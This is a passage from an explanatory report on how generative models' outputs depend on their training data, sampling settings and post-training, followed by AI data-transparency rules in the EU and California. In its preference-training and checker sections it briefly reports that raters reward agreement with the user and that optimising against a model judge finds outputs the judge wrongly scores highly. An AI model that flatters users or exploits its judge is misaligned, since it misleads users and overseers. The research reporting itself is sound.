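|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | (3, 0) | 3h₁ | 3 | −3 |
| clear | (0, 3) | 3h₂ | 3 | −3 |
| dark | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| grey | (1, 1) | h₁ + h₂ | 2 | −2 |

The score for "grey" is always the average of the other three, so "grey" can at best tie for first, whatever the prompt. Its probability cannot exceed 25% at any temperature, even if the corpus contains "The sky is grey" a million times. Only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the four words can occur. The limit comes from the arrangement of the weights, which puts the point for "grey", (1, 1), inside the triangle formed by the other three points. If the point is moved outside the triangle, to (2, 2), "grey" scores 4 and comes first when h = (1, 1). Training can usually find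 a better arrangement.

*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) searched 150 public models for such blocked tokens. It found none in the seven language models, which included GPT-2, and some in 13 of the 143 translation models. Nearly all the blocked tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were recognisable word stems. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and random weights, the researchers would expect no blocked tokens once the width exceeded about 30, and current models are far wider than that.

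Later theory also suggests that the effect on likely tokens is small. Godey and Artzi prove that, with suitable weights, a width of two is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability. In *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (2026), Basri and Jacobs show that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. They question whether the bottleneck limits language models much. However, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that the bottleneck partly restricts what models can express in practice.

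The output layer alone cannot explain why the models depart from their corpus, at least on the roughly 84,000 contexts Izzo tested. He replaced everything before that layer with freely adjustable numbers and fitted them to the corpus frequencies for those contexts. With 2,560 dimensions, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, his fit was far closer to those frequencies than any trained model's.

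The narrow output layer may do more harm during training. Corrections to the weights must pass back through it, and Godey and Artzi measured a loss of 95–99% of the correction signal's size in several model families. They then trained eight models on the same 11 billion tokens, changing only how many dimensions the output layer could use. The model with 4,096 dimensions matched the final error of the model with 32 after 700 million tokens, about 16 times faster. In another experiment, every text was a single symbol repeated. A model could represent this rule perfectly, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols the researchers found no training setting that taught it properly. A model may therefore lack an ability because training failed, even when the corpus is adequate and the network is large enough.

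### Why image generators do not simply copy

For image generators, the lowest possible training error leads to an even stranger result. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a perfectly trained diffusion model could produce only its training images. Such a model would compare the noisy picture φ with every training image xᵢ and give each a weight proportional to

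exp(−‖φ − a xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a²))

The number a rises from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. At each step, the model moves the picture towards the weighted average of the training images. As a approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero, so small differences in distance produce large differences in weight. One image gains nearly all the weight, and the picture turns into a copy of it.

Real generators make new pictures, so something must keep them from reaching this optimum. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which are restricted by locality and translation equivariance. Locality means that the network updates each pixel using only the patch of the picture around it. Translation equivariance means that it performs the same calculation everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Under both restrictions, the best possible model compares patches instead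 of whole images, and it can match a patch from any position in any training image. Different parts of the picture then come from different training images. With equivariance alone, the model could produce only shifted copies of training images.

In the simplest example, the training set is two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could return only those two. A local model with patches of 3 × 3 pixels can make a huge number of new pictures in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. A white picture with a black band two pixels wide across it meets this rule, but one with a single black pixel does not.

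Kamb and Ganguli tested their formula on small networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. They adjusted the formula's patch size to match each network, since the networks use large patches early on and small ones towards the end. They then gave the formula and the network the same starting noise. The median r², the share of variation between pixels that the formula explained, was 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and dataset. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) describes the agreement as close for individual samples.

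The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so separate parts of the picture can each develop into a leg, and nothing limits the total number.

Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. For a network with attention, the theory's median r² on 100 pictures fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only copies training images. The network's pictures often looked like the predicted patchwork reshaped into a coherent object. The theory therefore partly explains such networks, but it does not yet cover attention or the text prompts that guide commercial products.

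*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) has since extended the explanation to diffusion models that work with discrete tokens, though it holds less well when the dataset is small and either the patches are large or each token has many possible values. The theory implies that a picture can consist entirely of training material without resembling any single training image, which matters to anyone tracing its origins.

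### How sampling settings remove outputs

Sampling settings can prevent a word from ever appearing, even if the model assigns it a reasonable probability. Dividing the model's scores by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Top-p, another common setting, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and removes the rest. The table shows how these settings affect five possible words after "For dinner we had".

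| Next word | Original | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-p = 0.9 | T = 0.5, then top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 50% | 72.8% | 35.1% | 54.9% | 80% |
| soup | 25% | 18.2% | 24.8% | 27.5% | 20% |
| fish | 16% | 7.5% | 19.9% | 17.6% | 0 |
| curry | 7% | 1.4% | 13.1% | 0 | 0 |
| haggis | 2% | 0.1% | 7.0% | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature reduces how often "haggis" appears from once in 50 answers to about once in 860, and top-p removes it entirely. Using both settings also removes "fish", which would otherwise have appeared in about one answer in six.

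The effect grows quickly with passage length. If every word in a 20-word passage had the original distribution above, top-p would remove 9% of the probability at each word. Without top-p, only about 15% of passages (0.91²⁰) would contain none of the removed words, so top-p would rule out the other 85%.

Developers accept this loss because models tend to give too much probability to unsuitable words, and one bad word can spoil the rest of a text. The cutoff removes rare but correct answers along with the errors. Preference training may have narrowed the distribution before any of these settings apply. An auditor who sees only the final text cannot tell whether a missing word was absent from the corpus, badly learned or removed by the cutoff. If the auditor also had the probabilities from before the cutoff, they could at least recognise when it had removed a word.

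The tokenizer also affects the output, because sampling works on tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer may treat a year such as 1991 as one token, while LLaMA's splits it into four digits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests on biographies, the smallest LLaMA-style models needed GPT-2's tokenizer to store facts as well as GPT-2 did, but larger ones did not. Splitting a year also means that a sampling cutoff such as top-p applies to each digit. If a model gives every year from 1900 to 1999 about the same probability, a top-p of 0.9 leaves about 90 of them possible when each year is one token. When each digit is a token, the cutoff removes one option for the third digit and one for the fourth, which leaves only 81 years.

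## How post-training narrows and extends outputs

A base model gives more varied answers than the chatbot built from it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on Tulu 3, a family of models with a public version from each stage of post-training. They had each version continue the same poems many times. A separate model turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They defined diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between answers. The base model scored 45.4%, the version trained on sample answers 20.8%, and the version after preference training 10.8%.

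Post-training has also helped produce models that prove theorems no mathematician had managed to prove. Both effects depend on training data that is very different from a collection of web pages.

### Training on preferences

In preference training, the model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and people or another model choose the best. Developers often fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices. The reward model gives a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. The standard assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is again the function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, if A scores one point higher than B, about 73% of raters would choose A.

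The training algorithm then looks for weights that maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the distribution of answers from the model being trained, and π_ref is the distribution from the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Tulu's developers used a method with the same goal that skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the pairs.

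Post-training adds new data in the form of prompts, answers (mostly written by models) and ratings, which reflect the raters' tastes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that raters may give too much weight to an answer's opening words, length, formatting or agreement with the user, and that these biases pass easily into the finished model.

Zhang and colleagues add a liking for the familiar, which they call typicality bias. They used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness, and selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more probable more helpful. The researchers describe this with the formula

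r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness. A positive α means that raters reward typical text for being typical. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07. Putting this reward into the training goal gives the best possible model:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

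If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, γ is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. Lowering the temperature to a third of its value would change these three probabilities in the same way, but post-training makes the change in the model's weights, where a user cannot reset it.

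The estimates of α are better evidence that the bias exists than of its size, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Preferences also cannot explain all of Tulu's lost diversity, since more than half of its diversity disappeared during training on sample answers, before preference training began. That earlier loss is not inevitable, since training on examples can make a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

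### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined whether different companies' models also resemble each other. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The main results cover 25 models. For 79% of model-request combinations, the average similarity between a model's own answers exceeded 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, both began part of an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

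In the best-known example, models are asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of answers, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original answers they obtained. The weaver appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers, and the rest used many different images. Metaphors for time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried.

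They also argue that unrelated answers are a poor baseline, because any two replies to the same request share a subject and a format. Even answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all pairs did. Some convergence remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared. It is unknown whether people's answers would vary more, because people also compare time to a river, a comparison that goes back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

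Some tasks need no human baseline because the right distribution is known, as when a model is told to choose at random with equal chances. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the most likely option scored over 14 points higher than the alternative, which makes it at least 1.2 million times as probable. At a temperature of 2, the ratio would still be about 1,100 to one.

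Much of the lost variety remains in the weights. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of it by asking models for five answers with their probabilities instead of one. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and kept Tulu's diversity score at around 30% after preference training. Models asked directly for a US state kept naming states like California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the states with probabilities, its figures came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open web corpus. Auditors should therefore not conclude that a state is underrepresented in the training data just because a model rarely names it.

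It is harder to establish why different companies' models produce similar answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share sources of data or have been trained on other models' output, but note that developers do not disclose the details needed to check this. They also collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores agreed less with the human ratings among answers that people rated about equally. Part of that drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when scores vary less. But if a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer, and developers who use similar judges may push their models in the same direction.

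### Training on tasks that a program can score

The last stage of Olmo 3's training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the rater with a program. The model attempts each problem several times, often eight. The program gives each attempt a 1 if its final answer matches the answer key or its code passes a set of tests, and a 0 otherwise. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to favour the successful attempts, and the updated model makes new attempts.

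A developer has to supply problems and a way to score answers, but nobody has to write out the solutions, because the model trains on its own attempts. This is a weakness when the model rarely succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time. The rest of the time, all eight score zero and the algorithm has no success to reinforce.

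Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more reliably. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

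An invented test with two problems shows how the measure can reverse a ranking:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than base models when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but that base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Lucky guesses do not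 seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read a base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning brought out abilities the base model already had. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, extended those abilities more. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts per problem the tests allowed.

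The first researchers to reply argued that the training had been too short. In the 2025 ProRL project, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed to solve no matter how many times it tried.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of the average score. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, including some on a test outside the training data. As training continued, more and more problems that had been solvable became unsolvable, so the average could fall even while the model was gaining abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned sequence can overcome the lack of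 successes to learn from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers report which problems a model could solve before training but not after, since the final score doesn't show them.

Some of the "new" abilities may be rare ones that became common. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, on average, has about a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row.

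Studies of the networks' internals have not settled the dispute either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the final output probabilities but not how the network represents arithmetic errors. The two papers measured different things, so both could be right.

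The evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, sometimes weakening rare ones, but that it can also help the model solve problems it otherwise wouldn't solve in any realistic number of attempts.

### Proofs that no document contained

Mathematics is a good test of the common claim that language models only recombine their training data, because experts usually know whether anyone has published a proof of a famous conjecture.

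The Unique Games Conjecture is, roughly, that when many constraints have to hold at once, finding even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of it along with several hundred other results, which *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. A version of the proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step.

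Proofs in this field often encode a possible solution as a long, redundant string, so that reading a few positions is enough to detect errors. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her first impressions of the model's proof. She said it uses a strange new code, constructed recursively and unlike those specialists knew. She also complained that the paper invokes a lot of earlier work without explaining why it applies. The model thus had existing material to build on, but the construction was new to an expert who knew the literature well.

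The source of the ideas is clearer in an earlier result. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The key ideas came from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. Joining known ideas into an argument nobody had made could be called recombination, but most human mathematics does the same, so the term is little help in identifying what a model cannot produce.

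The corpus still limits what a model can produce. A model can in principle reach a theorem by reasoning, because the theorem follows from axioms and definitions that are in thousands of textbooks. But it cannot deduce a stranger's birthday or, for the vintage models, the result of a later election.

The proofs do not settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because outsiders cannot check how often the model's base version would have found the same arguments. OpenAI has not released either version.

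### Search with and without a checker

Suppose a model writes a correct proof of some theorem once in 10,000 attempts. In 50,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and it will produce five on average. Without a checker, the user has 50,000 texts that mostly look plausible. A perfect checker picks out the correct proofs, which can then also serve as training data. A reviewer who wrongly accepted 1% of the bad proofs would accept about 500 of them along with the five correct ones.

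The checker adds information that was not in the corpus because it can reliably judge text that nobody had written before. The search need not consist of thousands of separate answers, since an agent can try and discard many approaches in one long run. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

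Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, and the result does not depend on trust in the model. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. Only some of the October results have a Lean version. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

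An earlier test had no automatic check. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the attempts are hard to verify without expert review. After expert feedback, the company considered at least five probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

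A correct solution may also not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős, but the model had found solutions that were already in print. Lean would not have caught this mistake, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

Most requests have no automatic checker like Lean. No program can determine, for example, whether a eulogy is moving or a business plan is wise. A Scientific American interview with OpenAI researchers includes a similar point, that more loosely specified tasks will not be easy to judge as correct or not. Developers can use a reward model or another language model as the judge, but searching harder then finds whatever outputs that judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A product may therefore be excellent at proofs and still give nearly all its users the same metaphor.

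### What a list of web sources leaves out

Post-training adds several kinds of material that a list of crawled websites would not mention:

| Stage | What enters | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training on sample answers | Prompts and answers to imitate | People or a stronger model |
| Preference training | Alternative answers, ratings, instructions for raters | Models write most answers; people or models rate them |
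| Reinforcement learning on checked tasks | Problems, answer keys, tests, software tools to practise with | Developers, contractors, existing collections or programs |
| The same stage | The model's own attempts | The model, during training |

The last row can be by far the largest. To compare algorithms, Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem and up to 8,192 tokens per attempt. One pass through the problems could generate up to 131 million tokens. None of that text existed before training, and a developer doesn't need to keep it afterwards. To understand its influence, an auditor would need the problems, the scoring program and the version of the model that wrote the attempts.

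Even a complete list of a model's synthetic training data can leave out the prompt used to generate it, which can affect the model's performance. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions, had another model solve them, and trained three small models on the results. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. The average fell to 30.6% when the questions came from an ordinary prompt, but rose to 37.5% when the prompt asked for several questions with their probabilities over successive turns. The dataset size and the models that wrote the questions were the same in both cases, so disclosing only those facts would not have revealed the difference.

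In distillation, a student model learns from text generated by a teacher model, so its outputs also depend on the teacher's training. A developer could document every web page used to train a base model and then train it further on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, whose own corpus is not public. Such data can also pass on traits that are hard to see in the text.

Outsiders do not know how much of a closed product's behaviour comes from these later stages. The comparisons with Tulu and with Yue's base models were possible only because their developers had released the versions from before and after that training. Users of a closed chatbot usually get only the final version, so they cannot make the same comparison.

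## What developers disclose about data and models

People who have access only to the finished chatbot can still read what its developer publishes about it. Publishing this information used to be voluntary, but the European Union has required a public summary of training data for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and a similar California law took effect in January 2026. These summaries are free to read and take little technical skill to understand, but developers write them, and outsiders usually can't check them against the data.

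### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief*, a dataset's creators would record why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and how they distribute and maintain it.

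In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. These focus on who wrote or spoke the words, in which variety of the language, and who annotated them. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, describe the finished model, including its intended uses, test results for different groups of people, and some information about the training data.

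These formats suit datasets assembled by hand, such as a set of interviews with 200 people whom a linguist can describe. They suit a trillion-token web corpus less well, because no developer knows who wrote most of it.

Developers have documented their models unevenly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Only 44.2% of the models there had a model card, and the cards differed widely in structure and content.

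Commercial developers often described their training data in only a paragraph. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the documentation for Mistral Large 3, which lists public internet data, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and the inputs and outputs of Mistral's own products. Most of this list would apply to almost any commercial chatbot. Only the last item is informative, because customers can learn from it that Mistral trained on conversations with its chatbot, Le Chat.

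### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the major developers on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators. The researchers asked each company to report on its own practices, but for six companies they gathered the information themselves, partly with an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

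Twenty of the indicators concern data. They require a company to name its five largest sources of each kind of data and its web crawler, the program that collects pages. The company also has to disclose how websites can opt out, what it paid for licensed material, and how it treats its data workers. The most demanding indicator requires a description detailed enough for an outsider to rebuild the dataset. Other indicators cover model details that can affect outputs, such as which teacher models the model learned from and whether the company rounds the weights of the version it serves.

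The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall overstates how much information companies withdrew, because the team had changed the indicators. Stanford CRFM's overview of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), notes that the new edition sets a higher bar for several of them. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

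Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, received no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

Developers that release model weights varied widely in how much else they disclosed. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are more influential, averaged 30. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because a business can demand documentation before it signs a contract. IBM alone satisfied six of the indicators, which shows that a commercial developer can meet them.

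A high score means that a company has published a lot. It does not mean that anyone has checked the information.

### The European Union's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. The stated aim is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the six-page template for this summary as a "common minimal baseline".

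| Part of the template | What the provider has to report |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | Its name and contact details; the models covered; the types of material, with a rough size for each; when it last acquired data |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Which publicly available datasets it used |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data or obtained it from other third parties |
| 2.3 Crawled and scraped data | Its crawlers and the websites they collected from |
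| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on data from users of its products |
| 2.5 and 2.6 Synthetic and other data | Whether it trained on the output of other models, and which ones; anything not listed elsewhere |
| 3. Processing | How it respected opt-outs from text and data mining, and how it removed illegal content |

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* points out that the summary has to cover every stage from pre-training to post-training. Open Future had campaigned for exact figures on dataset size and composition, and criticises the template for using broad ranges instead. The template has three ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The largest corpus in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

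Maynard compared several providers' summaries in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, was in the same top range as GPT-5.5. The template also doesn't require providers to state how much of their data came from each source, so a company that licensed one small dataset gives the same answer as one that licensed nearly everything.

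Blankvoort and colleagues drew up 242 criteria for judging how well a provider has completed the template. An evaluator scores each item 1, 0.5 or 0, weights it by importance, and averages the results into a grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and a grade for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). In January 2026, they found only four summaries and a Microsoft document with a similar structure. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had not published one.

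The duty to publish has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz) suggested that the large companies were taking advantage of the delay. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that by 7 August, five days after enforcement began, researchers had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 models still lacked one. The lab has since found 80 summaries, and its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 46 models without one. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines helped.

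The first five models in this table are from the January assessment, and the rest are from the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
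| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

A summary can get a good grade without containing much information. Bria AI did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details. The weights reflect the researchers' own judgement, and the second evaluator checked the first one's scores instead of scoring independently, so small differences between grades mean little. The gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is much too large for these limitations to explain. Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data by saying that it follows personal information laws, and it left out the section on user data. However, it had not labelled the document as its official summary.

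By August, the typical grades were C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab found the same omissions again and again:

- **The version of Common Crawl.** Most providers name this public archive of web pages, which comes out in dated versions, but not the versions they used. With that information, the owner of a website could look up which of its pages were available to the developer. Filtering might still have removed them before training.
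- **The websites crawled.** No provider listed them, although the template has a field for them.
- **The crawler's name.** Some providers, including Mistral, left it out. Website owners need the name to block the crawler.
- **The models covered.** Google used one summary for a whole family of models, even though the models differed in how it had trained them. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.
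- **What the developer actually did.** Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did.

The summaries were also hard to find because no official register exists and each provider chooses where to publish, so some of those listed as missing may exist. The list includes four IBM models and two from Writer, although these companies had the two highest scores in the transparency index. So a company can score well on the index without publishing the legally required summary where researchers can find it.

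### What one summary tells a user

The Apertus summary shows how informative the EU template can be when a developer completes it carefully. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend the summary as an example to other providers. The answers below come from their assessment and Maynard's comparison.

| A user's question | What the summary offers |
|---|---|
| Which models does it describe? | Four: versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each as a base model and an instruction-tuned model |
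| Did the developer train on its users' data? | No |
| Did it buy licences or crawl the web itself? | No to both |
| Did it train on images, sound or video? | No, only on text |
| Which datasets did it use? | Public ones, which the summary identifies |
| How much text did it use? | A broad range |
| Is my essay in the corpus? | No direct answer, but the user can look in the public datasets |
| What share of the text is in my language? | The template does not require this |
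| Had the model seen the test questions? | The template does not require this |
| How much did data workers earn? | The template does not require this |

The user can investigate the essay further because Apertus is fully open. GPT-5.5's summary gives its users much less information. They learn that OpenAI trained on over 10 trillion tokens of text, as well as images, audio and video, and that it used data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, but they cannot search that material. In practice, the template is most helpful for models whose data are already public.

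### What California requires

California's law, AB 2013, applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the twelve topics that a developer has to cover on its website:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. how many data points they contain, as a range or estimate if necessary;
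4. the types of data;
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them;
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues;
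11. when it first used them in development;
12. whether it used synthetic data.

There is no template, and the law requires only a "high-level summary" of these topics. Shen and colleagues traced how the bill became less specific. An earlier version required "a description" of the data, but legislators weakened the wording after opponents raised concerns about feasibility and trade secrets. They later allowed general ranges instead of exact numbers of data points.

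The published documents differ in detail. OpenAI's is short and covers its systems together. It lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. OpenAI also states that it takes steps to reduce personal information and that users can opt out of training. Anthropic's document is the most detailed of those Shen and colleagues compared. It addresses all the required topics and includes some information on how the company acquires and processes data. According to Popular AI, xAI's document also names broad categories of data, such as public internet data and third-party material.

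An illustrator could learn from such documents that a company trained on public web pages, and perhaps in which years it collected them, but not whether a particular drawing was included. Shen and colleagues judged that even Anthropic's document was not specific enough to guarantee protection of copyright or personal data.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI sued to block the law. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, tests how much a US state can require developers to disclose about their data.

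One of xAI's arguments concerns trade secrets, information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. Trade secrets can count as property, and the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation. According to Hattingh (2026), *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, xAI claims as a trade secret its judgement about which datasets to use and how to use them. The company argues that competitors could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

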